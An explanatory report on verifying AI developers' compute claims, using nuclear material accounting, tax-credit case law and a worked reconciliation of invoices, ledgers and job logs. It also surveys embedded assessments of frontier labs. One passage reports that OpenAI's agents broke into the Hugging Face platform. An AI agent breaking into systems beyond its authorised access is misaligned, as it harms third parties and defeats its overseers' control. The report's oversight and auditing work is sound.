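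AWS says there is no industry standard for dividing a cloud's emissions among its customers. It uses one version of its method for data up to December 2024 and another for later data, so the year the MIT students compared probably combines the two. Computer Weekly's *Navigating the opaque fog of public cloud carbon footprints*, an opinion piece, criticises the large providers for using different metrics and in effect "marking their own homework". An auditor adding up compute from several providers should likewise ask each one how it defines an hour of use and whether that definition changed during the year.

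Compute is easier to verify than emissions in one respect, because cloud providers meter each customer's machine-hours and charge for them. Nobody meters an individual customer's emissions, so even AWS has to calculate them by dividing up a total. A provider normally loses money if it reports too few machine-hours, whereas it and its customer may both like a low emissions figure. An auditor therefore can't use the MIT ratios to judge how far off an estimate of accelerator-hours from spending would be. The price per hour varies by contract, but an auditor can read the contract, while MIT had no contract stating how much carbon a dollar of cloud services produced.

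### Plutonium and material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors begin with the plant operator's books. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the operator divides its activities into "material balance areas" and measures everything that enters or leaves each one.

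The general ledger shows how much material should be in the area. Source documents, such as signed delivery receipts, support the individual entries. Operating records describe what the plant did. At a reactor, they include the heat produced, which engineers use to calculate how much plutonium formed in the fuel. The inspectors compare the ledger with the operating records, update the ledger's total, and check the plant's records against the country's reports to the IAEA. In a compute audit, the corresponding records would be capacity totals, invoices and workload logs.

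The operator also periodically measures all the material that is actually there. This physical inventory provides the last term in the central formula of nuclear accounting:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 6,600 kg in spent fuel, ships 6,500 kg and ends with 590 kg. The ledger balance is 600 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. The unaccounted-for amount is negative if the operator finds more plutonium than the ledger balance.

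A gap between records and inventory is more worrying for some forms of nuclear material than for others. At a site that stores sealed fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them, and any gap means someone has made a mistake or removed something. At a plant that processes dissolved fuel, small gaps are normal because no measurement is exact. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares this with banking. A banknote has its value printed on it, but the uranium in a drum of powder can only be estimated. The handbook adds that unaccounted material doesn't prove diversion, but the amount is an estimate of how much could have been available to divert.

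Accelerator-hours can be counted, much like sealed nuclear fuel assemblies, because software can count whole chips and record when each job started and stopped. FLOP are more like nuclear fuel powder, which has to be measured rather than counted, because the total depends on an estimate of utilisation. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to explain even a modest gap in hours, but expect some difference between two calculations of FLOP.

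### When 1% is too much

The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as its "significant quantity", according to CNIC's *Data*, a web page from a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power. This is roughly the amount at which the IAEA can't exclude the possibility of a bomb. Once Japan's Rokkasho plant runs at its design capacity, it should extract 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel, according to an industry figure cited by the American campaign group SRS Watch (2023).

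For plants of this type, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% when the operator compares the books with the physical inventory. At Rokkasho's design capacity, that would be 66 kg a year, or about eight significant quantities. The 10 kg gap in the invented example would be well within normal measurement error, although it is more than enough for a bomb.

The 1% is a standard deviation, so in about a third of years the measured gap would be larger than 66 kg in one direction or the other even if nobody took anything. If the inspectors investigated only gaps above 109 kg, they would limit false alarms to 5% of years, but the removal of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 217 kg in a year before the inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing from the accounts alone.

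The same percentage error caused much less trouble at a small plant. The Karlsruhe plant in Germany, which closed in 1990, produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% error was only 3 kg. AI developers are moving toward much larger compute totals. For a developer that uses a billion H100-hours a year, a 1% error is 10 million hours, enough at 50% utilisation for almost two training runs at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

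More frequent accounting helps somewhat. If Rokkasho compared its books and stocks every month and still had a 1% error, the uncertainty in each comparison would be about 5.5 kg, and the chance of detecting the sudden removal of 8 kg would rise to 42%. But with 12 tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Inspectors could also easily miss a thief who took 700 grams a month.

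Monthly errors partly cancel out only if they are independent. Twelve independent errors of 5.5 kg would typically add up to about 19 kg over the year, but a scale that read 1% too high every month would produce the full 66 kg. A compute audit has the same problem if the auditor assumes 40% utilisation for every job when the true figure is 50%, because checking more jobs won't reduce the error.

Large gaps have occurred in practice. In 2003 a Japanese official said that the Tokai plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than initially estimated. The shortfall was 3% of the amount extracted and about 26 significant quantities. Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reported that the official attributed most of it to poor measurements and miscalculations. The accounts alone couldn't prove that explanation.

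### What inspectors add to the books

Because accounts can't reveal a small diversion at a large plant, inspectors gradually began collecting more of their own evidence. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces this change from the IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969. The inspectors there mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings from the operator's instruments, so any instrument error carried over into their notes.

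Some of the plant's commercial customers were already doing more. They paid for its services according to how much material it recovered, so their representatives took samples and sent them to their own laboratories. The IAEA later did the same, using a laboratory in Austria and eventually one on site. A developer that rents compute has a similar commercial motive to check its provider's meter. Nobody has that motive when a developer runs its own chips, so an auditor has more reason to measure compute use directly.

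At Karlsruhe, independent knowledge of the process revealed plutonium that the operator's figures left out. The operator filtered samples before analysing them, which removed small particles of undissolved fuel, so nobody measured any plutonium they contained. The particles passed through the plant into the waste and contributed to the material unaccounted for. Ehinger and Johnson say the quantities were certainly very small. The inspectors couldn't have found the cause by checking the operator's arithmetic, because the analysis was correct for the samples that reached the laboratory. A scheduler log similarly omits work that engineers start directly on the machines.

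The Karlsruhe inspectors also copied readings from the paper recorders on 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm what the operator said it had done. The readings came from the operator's own equipment, but falsifying them would have meant coordinating changes across many separate recorders. This suggests that an auditor should collect ordinary readings from several systems, such as power, cooling, network traffic and job logs, even if the developer controls all of them. The protection is weaker if one administrator can edit every system.

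Operators originally had to send the IAEA their design information only six months before a plant opened. By then they had usually finished building it, so any equipment that inspectors wanted had to fit around the existing pipes. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that inspectors should take part in the design from an early stage. Similarly, an AI developer could install separate power meters for each cluster while building a data centre, which is likely to be cheaper than adding them after training has begun.

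The greatest difference between plutonium and compute is that compute leaves no stock to count. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, calls physical inventories the most reliable way to detect material losses that build up over a long time. Inspectors who distrust the ledger can weigh the plutonium again. An accelerator-hour is gone once it passes, whether or not the chip was in use. The opening and closing stocks in the formula are therefore both zero, which leaves only the hours supplied minus the hours recorded as used or idle. An auditor can still count the chips, but can measure their use only as it happens.

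IAEA inspectors also differ from compute auditors in their powers and in the motives of those they inspect. They work under agreements with governments, while a compute auditor may depend on a contract with the developer. A country that wants a bomb may go to extraordinary lengths to hide 8 kg of plutonium. A developer just above a legal threshold might save only the cost of some evaluations and paperwork by underreporting its compute, although its motive would be much stronger if the threshold stopped it from releasing a model.

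### Computer costs and the research tax credit

Section 41 of the US tax code gives companies a credit for part of their research spending. It covers wages, supplies and payments to others for the right to use computers in qualified research. Depreciable equipment doesn't count as supplies, so a developer that buys its chips can't claim their purchase price. Research done outside the United States doesn't qualify.

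The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has interpreted the provision on computers narrowly. Its instructions for the claim form have required that the computer be off the company's premises and that the company not be its operator or primary user. A developer that rents an entire cluster for a year might fail the primary-user condition. An honest credit claim could therefore leave out most of a developer's research compute, so an auditor shouldn't use it as a total.

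Treasury regulations require a company claiming the research tax credit to keep records "in sufficiently usable form and detail" to show that its expenses qualify. Regulations issued in 2001 would also have required companies to document their research questions before or soon after starting work. The Treasury dropped that requirement after companies objected. A company without records made at the time can therefore still claim the credit, but it has to persuade the IRS or a court in some other way.

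Courts have sometimes accepted estimates. In *United States v. McFerrin* (2009), a trial court rejected a chemical company owner's claim because of poor documentation. The appeals court sent the case back, holding that if the owner could prove that qualified research took place, the trial court should estimate its cost from testimony and other evidence, including what employees remembered.

The same appeals court set a limit in *Shami v. Commissioner* (2014). The owners of a hair-care company had claimed much of the pay of two senior executives as research wages. The court upheld the decision to reject that part of the claim, because the evidence gave the judge no sound basis for estimating how much time the executives had spent on research. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), another appeals court rejected a claim for the design and construction of ships. The company had to show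 that at least 80% of its research activities were part of a process of experimentation. It had evidence of some experiments, but no principled way to calculate what fraction of its research activities they represented.

None of these three cases was about computer rental, but the same reasoning applies to a compute allocation disclosure. A developer might prove with published papers that its safety team ran experiments. To support a claim that those experiments used 10% of its compute, it would also need records of the hours used by them and by everything else. If the logs for a few jobs were missing, an auditor could estimate their hours from similar jobs. If the developer had kept no logs at all, the researchers' memories would be a very weak basis for the percentage.

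The practice of estimating undocumented expenses goes back to *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930), in which a Broadway producer had kept no receipts for his travel and entertaining. The court told the tax authorities to allow him some deduction, but said they could resolve doubts against him because he was responsible for the missing records. A compute auditor could apply the same principle, although the cautious figure depends on the claim. If the auditor estimates from incomplete logs that a safety project used between 2 million and 3 million accelerator-hours, they should count 2 million toward the developer's advertised safety share, but 3 million when checking whether a model crossed a legal threshold, if the work counts toward that model's training compute.

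Tax audits are much less useful for finding undeclared compute. A company claims the credit to reduce its tax, so the IRS mainly looks for expenses that don't qualify and has little reason to look for research the company never claimed. Like the accounts, a credit claim records only dollars, but it can still help an auditor check what the compute hours were used for. If a developer told the IRS that a rented cluster was doing research but told the compute auditor that it was serving customers, the auditor should ask for the job logs.

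## Reconciling the records: a worked example

Auditors can reconcile two records in either direction. They test occurrence by vouching, which means starting from a ledger entry and looking for the invoice that supports it. They test completeness by tracing, which means starting from an invoice, a bank payment or a job log and looking for the matching ledger entry.

Suppose the ledger contains a $12 million charge for cloud services and the auditor has no invoice for it. A financial auditor would worry that the charge is false, but in a compute audit it is more likely that the developer has an invoice it didn't hand over. The developer's reported hours usually come from its invoices, so vouching ledger charges to invoices also tests whether the set of invoices is complete.

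An auditor can also check invoices and workload logs against each other in both directions. If the log lists a job on chips that no invoice covers, the developer had capacity it didn't report. If an invoice covers hours that match no logged job, the chips were idle or did unlogged work.

### One developer's quarter

A hypothetical developer uses only rented H100s and makes four claims about July to September. It says that it bought 150 million accelerator-hours, that its largest training run used 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that a tenth of the compute its jobs used went to safety research, and that it carried out no undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP or more.

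The ledger shows compute costs of $500 million for the quarter. If 70 to 90% of that went on accelerators, the developer spent between $350 million and $450 million on them. At $4 an hour, $350 million buys 87.5 million hours, while at $2 an hour, $450 million buys 225 million. The claimed 150 million hours is well within this range, but so are 100 million and 200 million.

The invoices narrow the range to one figure. They list 150 million H100-hours at $2.80 each, or $420 million, plus $80 million of storage, networking and other services. The total of $500 million matches the ledger, and accelerators made up 84% of it.

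The invoice total matches the general accounts only after the auditor sorts the invoices by period of use. The invoices that arrived between July and September add up to $455 million, but $120 million of that was for June. September's invoice, for $165 million, arrived in October. Subtracting June's invoice and adding September's gives $500 million for the quarter.

At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 150 million hours could supply at most 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at 40% utilisation, those hours would be enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. The invoices support the claim about total hours, but they can't show how large any run was.

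The auditor then turns to the workload logs, which account for 140 million hours. The largest run used 50 million hours, other research 36 million, safety research 14 million and serving customers 40 million. At the 40% utilisation the engineers measured, the largest run comes to 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as claimed. Safety research used exactly a tenth of the logged hours.

### Ten million unexplained hours

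The developer paid for 10 million hours that don't appear in its logs. This gap is the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" at a nuclear plant. It is 6.7% of the total, slightly more than the 6% error that Larsen and Dean hoped their reporting system could achieve. At 50% utilisation, 10 million hours could supply 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the auditor can't yet accept the claim that there was no undeclared run.

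The hours might also belong to the largest run. That run is already well above the European threshold, so the question is whether it crossed 10^26.

| Hours counted toward the largest model | FLOP at 40% utilisation | FLOP at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million: the logged run | 7.1 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| 60 million: the run and the unexplained hours | 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
| 70 million: the run and 20 million hours of later training | 9.97 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
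| 80 million: all of these | 1.14 × 10^26 | 1.42 × 10^26 |

Adding the unexplained hours at 40% utilisation would not take the logged run over the 10^26 threshold, nor would raising utilisation to 50% without them, but doing both would. With the unexplained hours included, the run totals 60 million hours and crosses the threshold at about 47% utilisation, so it would be over if the engineers' measurement were about seven percentage points too low.

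The auditor can test that measurement against the size of the model. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and a training log that shows 29.7 trillion tokens, 6 × P × D gives 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Over 50 million hours, that implies 40% utilisation. If the run had used another 10 million hours at the same speed, the model would have processed about 35.6 trillion tokens, and the step counter in the training log should show the difference.

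The third row of the table concerns hours that the developer logged but may have misclassified, which could matter more here than a missing job. Because California's SB 53 also counts later training, the auditor has to search the 36 million hours of "other research" for work on the same model. If 20 million of those hours were reinforcement learning at 40% utilisation, the model would be 0.3% below the threshold. The true total would probably be lower, because reinforcement learning often runs at lower utilisation while the model spends much of the time generating answers.

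To explain the 10 million hours, the auditor would next ask for the provider's usage export. Suppose it shows that 6 million of them were reserved but unused, and the provider confirms this directly. The remaining 4 million hours could supply 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation, too little for an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP. If those hours belonged to the largest run, its total would reach 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

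This still leaves some room for error. A run that used 8-bit numbers and achieved 35% of the chip's higher 8-bit peak could come within 1% of 10^25 FLOP in 4 million hours. A run can also continue into the next quarter. Four million unexplained hours in each quarter add up to 16 million in a year, or 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The auditor should therefore carry unexplained hours forward from one quarter to the next.

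### An affiliate with its own contract

Now suppose that an affiliate of the developer bought another 30 million H100-hours for $84 million, also at $2.80 each, and that the developer didn't supply those invoices. Whether the accounts reveal the purchase depends on whether the developer controls the affiliate.

| Situation | Compute cost in the consolidated ledger | Invoices supplied | Difference |
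|---|---|---|---|
| No affiliate | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Affiliate inside the group | $584 million | $500 million | $84 million |
| Affiliate outside the group | $500 million | $500 million | None |

If the affiliate is inside the group, an auditor who vouches the consolidated ledger to the invoices will find $84 million of cost without an invoice. An auditor who worked only from the supplied invoices would trace every one to the ledger and find nothing wrong. Converting the ledger total to hours wouldn't reveal the gap either, because at the same prices and shares as before, $584 million gives a range of 102 million to 263 million hours, which includes both 150 million and 180 million.

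The extra hours affect every claim. Total compute rises to 180 million hours, and safety research falls from 10% of the logged hours to 7.8% of all the hours the group bought. A separate run of 30 million hours at 40% utilisation would use 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the affiliate had instead done part of the work on the largest model, that model's total would be 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold even if the engineers' measurements contained no errors.

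If the developer owns only 40% of the affiliate and doesn't control it, the ledger and the invoices match exactly, but both omit the 30 million hours. If the owners paid for the compute in proportion to their shares, the developer's bank statements might show its contribution of $33.6 million, probably recorded as an investment.

The model itself might provide further evidence. A 400-billion-parameter model trained with 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP would have processed about 47 trillion tokens. To do that training in the 50 million hours it logged, the developer would have needed 64% utilisation, far above the 40% its engineers measured. An auditor who knew the true token count would ask where the rest of the training took place. This check fails if the developer understates the token count or if the affiliate trained a separate model. The auditor would then depend on a cloud provider's reply about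 the affiliate, and would need the affiliate's name to request it.

### Evidence and claims compared

The ratings in this table are judgements. They apply to a developer that might choose convenient figures or leave out records but hasn't persuaded its suppliers to lie.

| Evidence | One training run | Total compute | Division among uses | No undeclared run | Main failure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
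| General accounts | Weak | Strong in dollars, weak in hours | Weak | Weak alone, but useful for finding missing suppliers | Unknown prices, and companies outside the group | Ledger and the papers behind the consolidated accounts |
| Invoices, contracts and billing data | Weak, apart from setting a maximum | Strong for rented capacity | Weak, because the developer writes the labels | Moderate | Withheld invoices or accounts | Unfiltered exports, if necessary without prices |
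| Purchase, lease and power records | Weak | Moderate for chips the developer controls | Weak | Moderate at known sites | Forged papers and undisclosed sites | Site visits and meter readings |
| Workload logs | Strong if the auditor can test them | Moderate | Moderate to strong | Weak alone | Jobs that nobody logged, or false labels | Job records, code and staff |
| Replies from suppliers | Weak to moderate | Strong for the suppliers asked | Weak | Moderate | Suppliers the auditor doesn't know about | The developer's permission |

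No kind of evidence is rated above "moderate" for the claim that there was no undeclared run. In the example, the auditor needed the invoices to find the 10 million hours, the provider's data to explain most of them, and the consolidated ledger to find the affiliate.

### What to ask for

An auditor should send the request list before the work begins, partly because some logs disappear within weeks. For the quarter in the example, it might read:

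1. A list of every company the developer controls or partly owns, with its share of each, and the papers showing which ones the consolidated accounts include.
2. All ledger entries from June to December, with supplier names and reference numbers, and the supplier master list. The extra months catch late invoices.
3. Permission for the developer's banks to send statements directly to the auditor.
4. Every contract, order form and side agreement for compute, including free capacity and exchanges for shares or data.
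5. Every invoice from a company that sells cloud services, chips or data-centre space, with unfiltered usage exports and the queries that produced them.
6. Signed permission for cloud providers, resellers and landlords to answer the auditor's questions.
7. For any chips the developer controls, the serial-number inventory, receiving records, leases and power readings.
8. The complete scheduler log, and the training log and settings for every run of more than 1 million accelerator-hours. At 50% utilisation, a run of that size is less than a fifth of the European threshold.
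9. The rules for classifying jobs, estimating idle time and converting between types of chip.
10. A statement signed by an executive that names the counting rule used and confirms that the other nine items are complete.

The signed statement proves little on its own, but it makes an omission harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The list of companies should come first because it determines which ledgers, invoices and supplier replies the auditor needs.

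### Where compute fits in the AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the best-known proposal for auditing AI developers, says that auditors can check compute properly only in the most demanding audits. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer's safety and security can give.

| Level | Length | Compute evidence | Estimated cost | Readiness, estimated in January 2026 |
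|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Statements about how the company trains its models | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Compute allocation records and samples of training and testing logs | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs, compute accounting with cryptographic protection, and continuous monitoring of compute use | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
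| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose, very uncertain estimates. They also assumed, when dating the top two levels, that companies and funders would soon invest significantly. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

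Audits at those two levels wouldn't detect undisclosed training runs. At AAL-3, an auditor could confirm that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold, provided the compute accounting was good enough and nobody had compromised the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs by a developer actively trying to deceive the auditors. Its measures include rewards for employees who report unaccounted compute.

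According to the paper, compute accounting is technically hard, so auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take developers' claims about compute on trust. The worked example suggests this is too pessimistic about total hours. The access lists for AAL-1 and AAL-2 omit invoices, ledgers and replies from suppliers, yet financial auditors examine such records every year without continuous monitoring. With those records, an AAL-2 auditor could have confirmed the 150 million hours and found an affiliate inside the group. An auditor with only the compute allocation records would have seen 140 million hours fully accounted for and had no reason to ask about the other 10 million.

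The paper's caution seems right for the claim about undeclared runs, and for utilisation, which the developer's own engineers measure. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of the invented company's compute bill for one quarter.

Brundage and colleagues also give a reason to check compute in an audit that is mainly about safety. An auditor can reach a correct conclusion about a company's best-known model and miss a riskier one that the company uses only internally. If a company can't account for its compute, it may not fully understand its own activities or may be misleading the auditor.

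### What outside assessors can see now

Outside assessors gained more access to AI developers in late 2026, but the published terms concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will study its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list of resources they may receive: model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and discussions with staff. The list doesn't include invoices, cloud billing data, scheduler logs or compute allocation records.

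| Assessor | Subject | Published access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records for that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and records of changes to training |
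| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The first two descriptions come from OpenAI's text, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's access might help with a claim about one run, because the number of tokens in the model's attempts gives some indication of how much computing they took. It wouldn't show how many chips OpenAI had or what the other chips were doing.

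Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organisation's own access is not comparable to that. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests they make for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six people, also with limited access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees the Apollo Research team can speak to and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. A developer could use any of those grounds to refuse a request for compute records.

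Anthropic's promise is broader. Its embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as the first evaluator. In October, it gave a six-person METR team employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

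Even employee-level access may not be enough for a compute audit. An engineer at a large company can often see the job queue, but few can open supplier contracts or the accounts of other companies in the group. An auditor would need the agreement to name the finance department's records. Independence could also be a problem, because Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

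In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House committing their companies to use independent external auditors. OpenAI describes its part as "independent assessments of our safety controls". That wording doesn't clearly cover a count of accelerator-hours, although an auditor could argue that a company needs to know what its chips are doing to control them.

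GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments start with at least three areas: how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned. Compute accounting isn't one of them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. If a developer claimed that it had trained no undeclared model above 10^25 FLOP, the evaluators would have grounds to ask for its compute invoices.

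Time would also limit the audit. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, as Mother Jones reported. A compute auditor can add up millions of job records with ordinary software, but might be tempted to let AI agents decide which jobs were safety research. A person should check a random sample of those decisions.

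### Keeping compute records confidential

Developers have good reasons to limit who sees these records. Knowing the price of $2.80 an hour would help a competitor negotiate with the same provider. A contract for 50,000 more chips would reveal how fast the developer plans to grow, and the parameters and tokens in a training log would show how it built its latest model. The risk is greater if the auditor also works for the developer's competitors, because staff could accidentally carry information from one client to another.

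Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, and Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing their solution. A "clean room" is an isolated place, physical or digital, for examining confidential records. A "clean team" is a group who may see the records but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or use devices that the developer monitors, but they would need somewhere private to discuss their findings.

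In the example, one team could examine the invoices and pass on only the number of H100-hours for each cluster and month. A second team could examine the jobs and report the logged hours in the same form. The lead auditor would find the 10 million missing hours by comparing the two tables, without the technical team learning any prices or the financial team seeing any code. The lead auditor would still need access to both sets of records, because the financial team might not understand some invoices without technical help. For instance, an engineer would recognise an invoice for "data services" as outside compute used to produce training data.

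Software might eventually make this comparison without anyone reading the underlying records. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested its PySyft system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The system ran in a protected area of H100 chips so each side could contribute confidential material to a model test. Brundage and colleagues note that these tests have covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Matching invoices to job logs is a simpler calculation than evaluating a model, but the auditor would still have to confirm that the developer had entered all its invoices.

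The developer's own internal auditors could also do some of the work. They are employees or contractors who report to the board, and companies normally intend them to have unrestricted access to internal information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that technical records such as logs and code make the auditors' conclusions more reliable, but that wider access raises the risk of a leak. An in-house team reduces that risk but is less independent. For a compute audit, internal auditors could match every invoice to the logs, and an outside auditor could repeat the matching on a sample it chooses.

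The auditor also needs to agree in advance what the public report may contain. Transluce must let OpenAI request redactions of non-public information, but it can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also report which access requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. A compute auditor could accept similar terms. Its published report might state that total hours were correct to within 1% and leave out the prices, the suppliers' names and the size of the model.

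Confidentiality doesn't justify every refusal to give an auditor access. When a company refuses without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, and they want a fair process for resolving disputes. If the developer in this example refused to share any usage data for the 10 million hours, the auditor could count them toward the largest run at 50% utilisation. The report would then state that the run might have reached 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP and that the developer had declined to provide records that could have shown otherwise.
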